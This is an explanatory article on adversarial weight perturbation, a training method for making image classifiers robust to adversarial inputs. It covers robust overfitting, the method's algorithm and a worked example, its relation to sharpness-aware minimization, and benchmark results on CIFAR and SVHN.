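# Adversarial weight perturbation combined with adversarial training on inputs

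## What is robust overfitting, and why does it matter?

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) is a technique for training neural networks, mostly image classifiers, so that small malicious changes to an input do not change the answer. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, proposed adding it to adversarial training, the standard defence, which trains a network on images that an attack has altered to fool it. A network trained this way resists attacks on its training images far better than attacks on new ones. Late in training, its resistance on new images usually starts to fall while its resistance on the training images keeps rising. Researchers call this decline robust overfitting, and AWP is one of the better-known attempts to prevent it.

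### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Alterations to images are usually too faint for a person to notice, and researchers fix their maximum size in advance. Much of the work uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images (50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing), each 32 pixels square and belonging to one of ten classes. The usual limit there is 8/255, which means the attack may raise or lower each colour value in each pixel by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, about 3% of the range. This is an ℓ∞ bound, which caps the largest single change. An ℓ2 bound instead caps the overall size of the alteration (the square root of the summed squared changes). Robustness always means robustness to one such bound, and a network that withstands attacks at 8/255 may still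 fail against larger or different kinds of changes.

Adversarial training, in the form that goes back to Aleksander Madry and colleagues, is a minimization with a maximization inside it:

$$\min_{w}\ \rho(w),\qquad \rho(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_w(x_i'),\,y_i\big)$$

Here f_w is the network with weights w, x_i is a training image, y_i is its correct label, and ε is the bound. The loss ℓ grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. The inner maximum picks, for each image, the permitted alteration x′ that raises the loss most. The outer minimum adjusts the weights so that the network classifies even those altered images correctly. The average ρ(w) is the adversarial loss.

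No one can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size, so practitioners approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from the image plus a little random noise. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value, which gives the direction in which a small change to that value would raise the loss, and moves every value a fixed distance α in that direction. Any value that has strayed more than ε from the original goes back to the edge of the permitted range. One step is then

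$$x' \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(x' + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x'}\,\ell(f_w(x'),y)\big)$$

where Π does the clipping. PGD-10 takes ten such steps, typically with α = 2/255, which is enough to cross the permitted range from one end to the other. Only then does training take a single step on the weights, using the altered images with their original labels. Ten gradient computations for the attack before each update make adversarial training roughly ten times as expensive as the ordinary kind.

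### How researchers measure robustness

Natural accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a specified attack. Since PGD may miss the worst alteration, robust accuracy measured with PGD alone can be too high but not too low. AutoAttack, the usual stricter test, runs four attacks with no settings to tune: two versions of PGD that adapt their step size, one that looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, and one that uses only the network's outputs. Wu and colleagues trained a wide residual network with plain adversarial training, and its robust accuracy was 56.10% under PGD with 20 steps and 52.60% under AutoAttack.

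The robust generalization gap is robust accuracy on training data minus robust accuracy on test data. Wu and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18, a common residual network with about 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training images). By the end, it withstood PGD-10 on 84% of the training images and 43% of the test images, a gap of 41 points. For ordinary training on unaltered images, they report that the corresponding gap was always under 10 points.

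### The fall after the learning rate drops

Most of that gap opens after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. A typical schedule starts the rate high and cuts it tenfold at fixed points, here after epochs 100 and 150. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust accuracy on test data jumps just after the first cut and then declines for the rest of the run, while the loss on attacked training images keeps falling. They named this robust overfitting. The accuracies here are converted from the error rates in their paper. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust accuracy fell from 56.8% at its peak to 48.6% at the end of training. It fell from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and from 61.0% to 54.4% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The largest drop was on ImageNet,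 which has a thousand classes, where further training of a publicly released model at a smaller bound of 4/255 lowered robust accuracy from 37.3% to 14.5%.

Because test robustness peaks before training ends, papers on robust overfitting usually report results for two checkpoints. The best checkpoint is the saved copy of the network with the highest test robustness, and the last checkpoint is the network at the end of training.

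In Wu and colleagues' run, the best checkpoint came at epoch 103. Around then, the network correctly classified about 60% of attacked training images and 53% of attacked test images, a gap of about 7 points. By epoch 200 the gap had grown by about 34 points, roughly 24 from a better fit to the training images and 10 from lost test robustness. If test robustness had stayed at its peak, the gap would still have been about 31 points, so a method can eliminate robust overfitting and leave most of the gap in place. A method can also nearly close the gap by fitting the training images badly, which is not an improvement.

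Researchers were slow to look for robust overfitting because ordinary training behaves differently. Practitioners usually train for as long as they can, since accuracy on new data tends to keep improving or hold steady. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, compared the two kinds of training on CIFAR-10. After the learning rate cut at epoch 100, test accuracy under ordinary training fell slightly, while test robust accuracy under adversarial training fell quickly.

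Rice and colleagues tried smoother learning-rate schedules and larger networks, but neither prevented robust overfitting. With the smoother schedules, robust test accuracy changed more gradually but still fell after its peak, and each peak was lower than the one reached by cutting the learning rate abruptly. Larger networks reached higher peaks, but the gap between the best and last checkpoints remained at every size.

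Robust overfitting also differs from catastrophic overfitting, a sudden and nearly total collapse in robust accuracy that can occur when training uses a one-step attack to save compute. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), robust accuracy under PGD-10 falls from 45% to 0.5% within a single epoch.

### Early stopping as the baseline to beat

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the best checkpoint from a training run instead of the last. Once it was applied to plain adversarial training, much of the apparent progress from new loss functions turned out to come from comparing one method's best checkpoint with another's last. TRADES, a method from 2019, replaces the adversarial loss with the ordinary loss on the unaltered image plus β times a penalty on how far the network's predicted probabilities shift under attack. A larger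 β favours robust accuracy over natural accuracy. Its reported 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was seen as a substantial advance over plain adversarial training. Rice and colleagues got 57.7% by stopping plain adversarial training early, with the same architecture and the same 20-step attack. They also ran TRADES to the end, and its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% at its best checkpoint to 49.4%.

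Choosing a checkpoint by its test score can inflate the result, because the test data take part in the selection. To measure this bias, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and used those to decide when to stop. Their PreAct ResNet-18 scored 53.1% this way, against 53.3% when they chose the checkpoint by test score. Many later papers, including that of Wu and colleagues, report the highest test score along the run. The small gap suggests that their results are not greatly inflated, though a bias of a few tenths of a point still matters when methods differ by one point.

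They then ran the usual cures for overfitting on the same network: penalties on the size of the weights, cutout (blanking out a square of the image) and mixup (training on blends of two images). They also tried extra unlabelled data, in the manner of robust self-training (RST). RST first trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled images and uses it to guess labels for a large pool of unlabelled ones. It then runs adversarial training, with the TRADES loss, on both sets together. In terms of robust accuracy, and with each method at its best setting, Rice and colleagues' results were these:

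| Method (CIFAR-10, 8/255) | Best checkpoint, % | End of training, % |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 53.3 | 53.1 (the checkpoint chosen) |
| ℓ1 penalty on weights | 51.4 | 47.0 |
| ℓ2 penalty on weights | 53.6 | 44.8 |
| Cutout | 53.3 | 51.2 |
| Mixup | 53.7 | 50.9 |
| Extra unlabelled data | 59.8 | 52.9 |

When trained to the end, none of these methods beat early stopping alone. Combined with early stopping, the penalties and image augmentations added at most 0.4 points of robust accuracy, while extra data raised the peak by about 6.5 points. With extra data, robust accuracy then fell to 52.9% by the end of training. That drop looks like robust overfitting in the table, but Rice and colleagues attributed it mainly to test robustness varying widely from epoch to epoch.

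So early stopping became the baseline to beat. But it ends training when the network has fitted only about 60% of the attacked training images. The open question was whether another method could let training continue and make some of the extra fit generalize to new images.

### Is it still observed?

Robust overfitting appears in most recent experiments with standard recipes. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, and its robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 108. The later decline was severe at larger perturbation bounds and much milder at 2/255, where the task is closer to ordinary training.

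In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether robust overfitting depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual optimizer, the robust accuracy of a PreAct ResNet-18 fell from 45.81% at its best checkpoint to 41.73% at its last, and that of a wide residual network fell from 44.11% to 37.23%. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, also overfit, and the larger of the two tested dropped from 34.26% to 25.61%. Muon, a newer optimizer, had mixed results, with a fall of almost three points on one wide network and a tiny rise on a wider one. Yan and colleagues still recommend early stopping with either optimizer. They selected the best checkpoints on a small validation subset and warn that this may bias the selection, but a fall of seven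 or nine points is too large for that bias to explain.

Some methods remove the decline. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a variant called BETA-AT, in which the attack and the weight update pursue separate objectives. Its best and last checkpoints score about the same, but its best checkpoint is only comparable to those of older methods, so its advantage is that training doesn't need to stop early. Training on softened labels from a teacher network also helps; Wei and colleagues cite a rise from 41% to 48% on CIFAR-10. Weight averaging, which uses a running average of the weights during training as the final model, is another common remedy, but according to *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), it and early stopping only partly relieve the problem.

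### Why a flat region might carry over to new data

AWP starts from an older idea about where in the space of weights training should end. The loss landscape over weights is a surface in which each point is a setting of the weights and the height is the average loss at that setting. Training moves downhill on this surface. For adversarial training the height is ρ(w), and each point needs a new attack, because the images that fool one set of weights worst are not the ones that fool a neighbouring set worst.

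The training images and the test images each define a loss landscape over the weights. If both sets come from the same source, the two landscapes should be similar but not identical. In a toy case with a single weight w, the training loss is aw²/2, a valley with its minimum at w = 0 and curvature a, and the test loss is the same valley shifted sideways by a small distance s. Training settles at w = 0, where the training loss is zero and the test loss is as²/2. With s = 0.1, the test loss is 0.005 in a gentle valley (a = 1) and 0.5 in a narrow one (a = 100), so the same shift raises the test loss 100 times as much in the narrow valley.

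Real landscapes have millions of dimensions, and test loss is not a shifted copy of training loss, so the argument is only a reason to try something. It does suggest why robust overfitting starts when it does. With a large learning rate, the weights cannot stay in a narrow valley because each step overshoots and lands on the opposite wall. Xu and Zhang, in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, treat the loss as locally quadratic and derive a curvature limit of 2(1 + κ)/η, where η is the learning rate and κ is the momentum, the share of the previous update that carries over into the next. At the common setting κ = 0.9, the first tenfold cut in the learning rate, from 0.1 to 0.01, raises the limit from 38 to 380. The weights can then enter narrower valleys, where the loss on attacked training images is lower and, if the toy case is any guide, the loss on attacked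 test images is higher.

Keeping the learning rate high would keep the weights out of narrow valleys, but it would also stop them from settling where ρ(w) is low. AWP leaves the learning rate schedule unchanged and computes each update at weights shifted a small step in the direction that raises ρ(w). In a narrow valley, this shift is enough to make the loss high, even when the learning rate is small.

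## How does a training step with adversarial weight perturbation work?

A training step with AWP begins with an attack on the images in the batch, as in ordinary adversarial training. One extra gradient computation then shifts the weights slightly to raise the loss on the altered images. The optimizer computes the update at the shifted weights and applies it to the original weights. Each shift lasts for one update, and the finished network runs without it because the attacker in this setting can alter images but not weights.

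### The objective

The adversarial loss ρ(w) is an average over training images, so a low value guarantees little about new ones. Wu and colleagues add a term for flatness, which is the amount by which the loss rises when the weights move by a small vector v:

$$\min_{w}\ \Big\{\rho(w)+\big[\rho(w+v)-\rho(w)\big]\Big\}\;=\;\min_{w}\ \rho(w+v)$$

The two copies of ρ(w) cancel, leaving the adversarial loss at the shifted weights. For v, they take the shift that raises the loss most within a small allowed set V, rather than a random one. Written out, the problem is

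$$\min_{w}\ \max_{v\in V}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_{w+v}(x_i'),\,y_i\big)$$

Because of the cancellation, this objective does not reward flatness in itself. A flat network whose loss climbs from 0.5 at w to 0.6 at the worst nearby point does no better than a sharp one whose loss climbs from 0.2 to 0.6. The size of V determines how much flatness counts, since the objective has no separate setting for it.

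In the published reviews of *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, one reviewer doubted that the bracketed term measures flatness, because training could shrink it by raising ρ(w) instead of lowering ρ(w+v). The reviewer suggested using its absolute value or its square. Raising ρ(w) would shrink the term on its own, but it doesn't help in the full objective, where ρ(w) cancels. Because V includes the zero shift, the term is never negative, so taking its absolute value would change nothing. Squaring it would change the objective, because the two copies of ρ(w) would no longer cancel.

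### One shift for all the images

An attacker can alter each image separately, so the maximum over inputs sits inside the sum. All images share one set of weights, so the maximum over weights sits outside the sum, and a single v has to raise the average loss. Wu and colleagues describe the altered image as a "local" worst case for one example and the shifted weights as a "global" worst case for the model, and they argue that the two complement each other.

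"Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization" also states that the two maximizations are not exchangeable. Strictly, choosing the weight shift v and all the altered images together gives the same maximum in either order. But the weight maximum cannot be moved inside the sum over images, because each image would then get its own shift. A shift that raises the loss on one image may lower it on another, so separate shifts make the average loss at least as high as any shared shift could, and usually higher. That average would describe a collection of different networks and reveal little about the neighbourhood of the one being trained. In practice, the shared shift covers a batch, often 128 images, because a pass over the whole training set before each update would take far too much computation.

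### The algorithm

For each batch of m images, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Set v to zero. Run K₁ steps of PGD on each image against the network with weights w+v.
2. Hold the altered images fixed and take K₂ gradient steps on v, in the direction that raises the average loss of the batch.
3. Repeat the attack and the weight steps until they have run A times in all.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss on the altered images at w+v, and apply it to w.

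The step on v works layer by layer. For layer l, with weights w_l, it is

$$v_l\leftarrow \Pi_\gamma\!\left(v_l+\eta_2\,\frac{g_l}{\|g_l\|}\,\|w_l\|\right),\qquad g_l=\nabla_{v_l}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(f_{w+v}(x_i'),y_i\big)$$

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. Dividing by ‖g_l‖ discards the length of the gradient and keeps its direction. Multiplying by ‖w_l‖ turns the step size η₂ into a fraction of the layer's weights. The projection Π_γ shrinks any shift that has grown too long, so that

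$$\|v_l\|\le\gamma\,\|w_l\|$$

in every layer. With one weight step of size η₂ = γ, each layer moves exactly to its limit. If the loss were a straight slope near w, this would be the worst allowed shift, and the loss would rise by γ times the sum over layers of ‖w_l‖‖g_l‖. So AWP roughly penalizes the size of the gradient, which is large on the walls of a narrow valley.

With the paper's default step size, γ/(A·K₂), the steps together cover a distance of at most γ‖w_l‖, so the shift stays within the permitted region and the projection has no effect. The projection matters only with larger steps.

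The last line of the algorithm, in the paper's form, is

$$w\leftarrow (w+v)-\eta\,\nabla_{w+v}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(f_{w+v}(x_i'),y_i\big)-v$$

where η is the learning rate. The same reviewer asked why the formula adds v only to subtract it again. The two cancel, and the update is just w minus η times the gradient at w+v. The longer form follows what a program does: it moves the weights, computes the gradient there, updates and moves back. If the program left out the return, the shifts would pile up, and every batch would push the weights uphill.

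This procedure approximates the objective in several ways. The attack looks for the worst images for w and does not run again after the weights move, so those images may no longer be the worst for w+v. A single gradient step replaces a full search over weights. The update also treats v as a constant, although v depends on w through both the gradient and the weight norms. Wu and colleagues use experiments to support the claim that this is good enough, and leave guarantees for the maximization to later work.

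Later methods change which images they use to compute the weight perturbation, as in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022), or which weights they perturb. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) perturb only the small low-rank matrices that they add to a large pretrained network.

### Why the limit is relative

The bound ε on the images is a fixed number, but the bound on the weights is a fraction of each layer's norm. One reason is that layers differ in scale, so no single absolute limit would suit them all. The other is a symmetry of networks that use ReLU, a nonlinearity that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying a ReLU's input by 10 multiplies its output by 10, so, ignoring bias terms, one can multiply a layer's weights by 10 and divide the next layer's by 10 without changing the network's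 output.

Suppose two neighbouring layers both have norm 5, and each shift is limited to an absolute 0.05, which is 1% of the norm. The rescaling changes the norms to 50 and 0.5 without changing the function the network computes, but the same 0.05 is now 0.1% of one layer's norm and 10% of the other's. The worst-case loss would then change, so a network could look flatter through rescaling alone. With a relative limit of 1%, the permitted shifts become 0.5 and 0.005. The worst-case loss then stays the same, because each shift permitted before the rescaling has a counterpart afterwards, ten times as large in one layer and a tenth as large in the other, with the same effect on the outputs.

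Batch normalization, a layer that rescales each channel to a standard mean and spread over the batch, adds a related symmetry. If it directly follows a convolution, multiplying the convolution's weights by 10 doesn't change the output. A weight shift of fixed size would then have a tenth of the effect, while one scaled in proportion to the weights would have the same effect as before.

A limit per layer doesn't remove every ambiguity of this kind. Multiplying the weights leading into a single unit by 10 and dividing those leading out of it by 10 leaves the function unchanged. But it changes the norms of the two layers without scaling all the weights in either layer by the same factor, so the set of permitted shifts changes too. When Wu and colleagues plot the loss landscape, they scale their random directions filter by filter, which is finer than the layer-by-layer scaling in the training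 step.

### A worked example

As an example, let a linear classifier have weights w = (3, 4), so that ‖w‖ = 5, and let the input x = (0.4, 0.2) have label +1. The score is w·x = 2.0, so the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)) for a positive label, is 0.127. The input perturbation can change each coordinate by at most 0.1, and γ is 0.01.

The attack lowers the score as much as the perturbation limit allows. Both weights are positive, so it subtracts 0.1 from each coordinate and gets x′ = (0.3, 0.1). The score falls to 1.3 and the loss rises to 0.241. Because the model is linear, this is exactly the worst permitted input, and PGD would reach the same point.

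The weight step comes next. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is −0.214 × (0.3, 0.1) = (−0.064, −0.021), where 0.214 is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. The shift v points in the same direction as the gradient and has length γ‖w‖ = 0.05, so v ≈ (−0.047, −0.016). At w+v ≈ (2.953, 3.984), the score on x′ is 1.284 and the loss is 0.244. The weight step adds about 0.003 to the loss, compared with 0.114 from the attack on the input.

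The gradient at the shifted weights is −0.217 × (0.3, 0.1) ≈ (−0.065, −0.022). With a learning rate of 0.1, the step moves the weights from (2.9526, 3.9842) to (2.9591, 3.9864), and subtracting v then gives (3.0065, 4.0022). Plain adversarial training would have given (3.0064, 4.0021). The update with weight perturbation has the same direction as the plain update and is about 1% longer.

With a single image, the shift can only lengthen the update, but with a second image it can also change the update's direction. The second image here is x₂ = (0.2, −0.4) with label −1, and its worst permitted input is (0.3, −0.3). The classifier barely classifies this input correctly, and the loss of 0.554 is more than twice that of the first image. The table compares the loss at w with the loss under one shared shift and under a separate shift for each image.

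| Altered image | Loss at w | Loss with the shared shift | Loss with a private shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.1), label +1 | 0.2410 | 0.2407 | 0.2444 |
| (0.3, −0.3), label −1 | 0.5544 | 0.5628 | 0.5634 |
| Average | 0.3977 | 0.4018 | 0.4039 |

The shared shift is v ≈ (0.020, −0.046). It raises the loss on the harder image and slightly lowers the loss on the easier one, because the harder image's larger gradient dominates the average. Moving the weight maximum inside the sum would give each image its own shift and raise the average loss by 0.006, compared with 0.004 for the shared shift. At the shifted weights, the harder image contributes about 1% more to the update than in plain adversarial training, and the easier one contributes 0.1% less.

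Changes of 1% are too small to matter on this surface because the logistic loss of a linear model curves very gently. The step has more effect where the curvature is high. The one-weight valleys from the previous section show this, with loss aw²/2, curvature a = 1 (gentle) or a = 100 (narrow), a learning rate of 0.01 and, for simplicity, a shift with a fixed length of 0.02. Starting from w = 0.01 in the narrow valley, an ordinary gradient step lands exactly on the minimum. With the shift, training computes the gradient at 0.03 and moves the weight to −0.02. The next gradient, computed at −0.04, moves it to +0.02, and it then alternates between those two points. In the gentle valley, the same rule brings the weight to within about 0.0002 of the minimum. Without the shift, the same low learning rate would have let the weight settle in either valley.

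### Defaults and cost

The paper's standard settings are ten PGD steps on the images (K₁ = 10), one step on the weights (K₂ = 1) and no repetition (A = 1). Wu and colleagues set γ to 0.005 in their main comparison of methods and to 0.01 in a set of smaller runs.

In the experiments used to choose the defaults, 1, 5 and 10 weight steps gave almost the same test robustness for a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Alternating between the attack and the weight step two or three times brought small gains but took much more computation. Measuring the size of the shift by the sum of absolute values instead of the root of the sum of squares also made almost no difference. For images, in contrast, a single attack step can lead to catastrophic overfitting. One step is probably enough for the weights because the shift is so small. Over a distance of 0.5% of a layer's norm, the loss is probably close to linear,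 so one step gets close to the worst point.

Wu and colleagues report that AWP adds about 8% to training time. This roughly matches the number of gradient computations, since plain adversarial training needs eleven per batch and AWP adds a twelfth, or 9% more. Two of the four reviewers had expected training time to at least double, which would happen if the weight step required a new attack on the images. By default, the weight step reuses the images that the attack has already produced. A second alternation does require a new attack, which brings the total to 23 gradient computations per batch. AWP also has to store v, which takes about as much memory as the weights.

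### Versions for TRADES, MART and RST

AWP needs only a loss that depends on the weights and on altered images, so it works with most variants of adversarial training. Wu and colleagues give versions for three of these variants, changing only the loss.

In the version for TRADES, the attack looks for the image x′ whose predicted probabilities differ most from those for the natural image x, using a measure of difference between distributions called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Both predictions come from the network at w+v. The weight step and the update then use the whole TRADES loss,

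$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f_{w+v}(x),y\big)+\beta\cdot\mathrm{KL}\big(f_{w+v}(x)\,\|\,f_{w+v}(x')\big)$$

where CE is cross-entropy, the ordinary classification loss. So the weight adversary here also raises the loss on natural images, which plain adversarial training doesn't include at all.

MART, a method that puts extra weight on images the network already gets wrong before any attack, creates x′ with the ordinary attack on the classification loss. Its training loss is the sum of a stricter cross-entropy on x′, which also penalizes the probability of the most likely wrong class, and a KL penalty like that of TRADES. The KL penalty is multiplied by one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct label on the natural image, so if that probability is 90%, the image gets a tenth of the penalty. The version with AWP uses this loss to compute both the weight perturbation and the weight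 update.

RST, the method that adds unlabelled images, already trains with the TRADES loss, so the TRADES version of AWP applies to it directly.

### From the paper to the code

Wu and colleagues made their code public. The pseudo-code in the paper applies the weight step to every layer and every batch from the start of training, but it doesn't specify some details needed to reproduce the results.

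One choice is whether to run a warm-up, meaning some epochs of plain adversarial training before the weight shifts begin. Indirect evidence suggests that the public code has an option for this. *A2 efficient automated attacker for boosting adversarial training*, a later project that took its basic code from AWP, has a setting named awp-warmup. Its instructions set this to 0 for runs with AWP, which agrees with the pseudo-code, and to 200 for runs without, which would keep AWP off throughout a 200-epoch run.

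Other researchers use a warm-up. *Geometry-aware Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* presents a modified form of AWP, and its instructions include an example of plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a five-epoch warm-up, γ = 0.0125 and ten weight steps per batch. The TRADES example, which uses an ℓ2 bound on the images, has no warm-up, γ = 0.005 and the same number of weight steps. Results labelled AWP or a variant of it can therefore differ in when the weight shifts start, how large they are and how many steps produce them, so a comparison may reflect these settings as much as the methods.

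The paper's formulas do not specify whether a layer's weights include the two learned numbers that batch normalization uses for each channel, one to multiply the rescaled values and one to add to them. If each set of these numbers had its own limit, the added numbers, which usually start at zero, would at first have a limit of zero and could not be perturbed. Batch normalization also keeps running averages of each channel's mean and spread for use at test time. If a program computes gradients at w+v in training mode, those averages will include statistics from the perturbed network, although the network uses the weights w at test time. The mismatch is probably slight when γ is half a per cent, but it grows with γ.

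### The relation to sharpness-aware minimization

In the same year, Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, proposed nearly the same step for ordinary training, without attacks on the images. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) seeks weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. Its objective is

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\|e\|_2\le r}\ L(w+e)+\lambda\|w\|_2^2$$

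where L is the average loss on unaltered training images, e is the shift of the weights and r is its largest permitted length. The last term is the familiar penalty on large weights. In a first-order approximation, the worst shift is e = r·g/‖g‖, with g the gradient of L at w. SAM computes that gradient, moves to w+e, computes the gradient there and applies it to w. AWP takes the same sequence of steps on the adversarial loss. The worked example shows how close the two are: its shift has length 0.05, which is the default radius that Foret and colleagues recommend for SAM. A SAM step on the altered image x′ would give exactly the same v. On the natural image, which SAM would actually use, the shift would be (−0.045, −0.022).

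Both methods ignore how the shift itself depends on w, which would add second derivatives of the loss. When Foret and colleagues included this dependence in a first experiment, the results got worse. This surprised them, and they left the reason to future work.

SAM and AWP differ more in how they limit the weight shift than in their loss. SAM has one absolute radius for the whole network and divides it among the layers in proportion to their gradients. If two layers both have norm 5 and their gradients have norms 0.3 and 0.4, a radius of 0.05 gives them shifts of 0.03 and 0.04. AWP with γ = 0.01 shifts each layer by 0.01 × 5 = 0.05, regardless of its gradient norm. Rescaling ReLU layers therefore affects SAM but not AWP. If one layer's weights are multiplied by 10 and its neighbour's are divided by 10, the first layer's gradient becomes ten times smaller and the neighbour's ten times larger.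 Under SAM, the first layer then gets a smaller shift than before, and its neighbour gets nearly the whole radius.

SAM and AWP each add one gradient computation per update. Ordinary training needs only one, so SAM takes about twice as long. AWP adds one to eleven others, so the relative increase is much smaller. To allow for SAM's extra computation, Foret and colleagues also trained the networks without SAM for twice as many epochs and reported the better of the two results. SAM still reduced the error of a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 from 2.2% to 1.6%. *Regularizing Neural Networks via Adversarial Model Perturbation*, published in 2021, takes the same approach in ordinary training, with a worst-case shift of bounded size at every point in weight space.

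Foret and colleagues also tested how many images should share a shift. When they trained on several processors, each processor computed a shift from its own part of the batch, and they averaged the resulting gradients. SAM worked better this way than with one shift for the whole batch, and they recommend it. Smaller groups are closer to giving each image its own shift, which the AWP objective rules out. The AWP formulas use one shift for all m images in the batch, so anyone who trains with AWP on several processors has to choose whether to follow the formulas or let each processor compute its own shift.

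## How much of the gap does it close?

On CIFAR-10, AWP removes nearly all of the drop in test robustness late in training and raises the peak by two or three points under PGD. It also narrows the gap between training and test robustness, but at larger perturbation sizes this is partly because the model fits the attacked training images less well. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* provided the first evidence in 2020. Other researchers have since repeated some of its experiments and confirmed the gain at the peak, although it is about one and a half or two points under AutoAttack.

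### The late decline and the peak

Wu and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 for 200 epochs, with and without AWP, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They used Rice and colleagues' settings, training with PGD-10 and an input perturbation bound of 8/255 under ℓ∞ or 128/255 under ℓ2. They tested against PGD with 20 steps (PGD-20). Each number below is the mean robust accuracy over five runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points.

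| Data and bound | Plain, best | Plain, last | AWP, best | AWP, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 52.79 | 44.44 | 55.39 | 54.73 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 27.22 | 20.82 | 30.71 | 30.28 |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | 53.36 | 44.49 | 59.12 | 55.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 69.15 | 65.93 | 72.69 | 72.08 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 41.33 | 35.27 | 45.60 | 44.66 |
| SVHN, ℓ2 | 66.87 | 65.03 | 72.57 | 67.73 |

AWP looks best in comparisons of last checkpoints. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, the last checkpoint gains 10.3 points. About 7.7 of them come from reducing the late decline from 8.4 points to 0.7. Early stopping avoids the same decline without weight perturbation, so these points matter little to someone who already keeps the best checkpoint. The other 2.6 points come from a higher peak, which early stopping cannot provide. On CIFAR-100, the last checkpoint gains 9.5 points, with 6.0 from the smaller decline and 3.5 from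 the higher peak.

On CIFAR-10, the network trained with AWP had higher test robustness throughout training than the one trained without it, under both bounds.

AWP closes the gap less consistently on SVHN. Under ℓ∞, it reduces the decline from 8.9 points to 3.3, so a good deal of robust overfitting remains. Under ℓ2, the decline grows from 1.8 points to 4.8 because AWP raises the peak by 5.7 points and the last checkpoint by only 2.7. AWP improves both checkpoints in all six settings, as Wu and colleagues emphasize, but early stopping is still worthwhile on SVHN. Plain adversarial training peaks around epoch 10 on SVHN, far earlier than on CIFAR, so the overfitting there may be partly a different process.

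### How much of the narrowing is real

In the plain CIFAR-10 run described earlier, the gap reached 41 points by the end of training. AWP raises robust accuracy on test images at that stage by about 10 points, a quarter of the gap. Any further narrowing has to come from lower robust accuracy on the training images.

Some of the narrowing comes from lower robust accuracy on the training images. Wu and colleagues trained the same network with a range of perturbation sizes γ and measured robust accuracy on both training and test images. As γ grows, the loss landscape becomes flatter and the gap between the two accuracies shrinks. The gap is smallest at γ = 0.02, where both accuracies have fallen. The network with the smallest gap is therefore not the most robust, so the gap alone is a poor guide for choosing γ.

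A larger weight perturbation keeps the weights out of more narrow valleys in the loss, including some where the network fits the attacked training images well. Up to a point, the lost fit would not have carried over to new images anyway. Past that point, it becomes hard to find weights that still work after the perturbation, and the network gets worse on all images.

Test robustness improved clearly for γ between 0.001 and 0.005, and in another comparison from the same paper the useful range extended to 0.01. Smaller values had too little effect on the loss landscape to help. The best γ differed between TRADES and plain adversarial training, but the useful ranges overlapped, so a value chosen for one loss is a reasonable first guess for another. The sweep scored each γ on test images, which can slightly overstate robustness at the chosen value, but this bias is probably small because a range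 of values helped.

The paper gives two values of γ for its main CIFAR-10 result, 0.01 in the description of the experiments on three datasets and 0.005 in the comparison with other regularizers. The same robust accuracies, 55.39% and 54.73%, appear in both places, so one of the values is probably a mistake. It makes sense to run both when reproducing the numbers.

### Larger networks and stronger attacks

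A gain under PGD might only mean that the attack has become less effective, so Wu and colleagues also tested their models with AutoAttack. They trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with γ = 0.005. These are the robust accuracies for three training losses, all with WideResNet-34-10, which is 34 layers deep and ten times the standard width.

| Training loss | PGD-20, plain | PGD-20, AWP | AutoAttack, plain | AutoAttack, AWP |
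|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 56.10 | 58.14 | 52.60 | 54.04 |
| TRADES | 56.33 | 59.27 | 53.08 | 56.17 |
| MART | 58.56 | 60.68 | 51.10 | 54.23 |

For plain adversarial training, AWP's gain falls from 2.0 points under PGD-20 to 1.4 under AutoAttack. For TRADES it hardly changes (2.9 and 3.1), and for MART it rises from 2.1 to 3.1. Under SPSA, an attack that estimates the network's gradients from its outputs instead of computing them, the gains are 1.3 points for plain adversarial training, 2.8 for TRADES and 3.9 for MART. A defence that only made the gradients useless to an attacker would show little or no gain under SPSA, so AWP's gains are unlikely to come from this effect.

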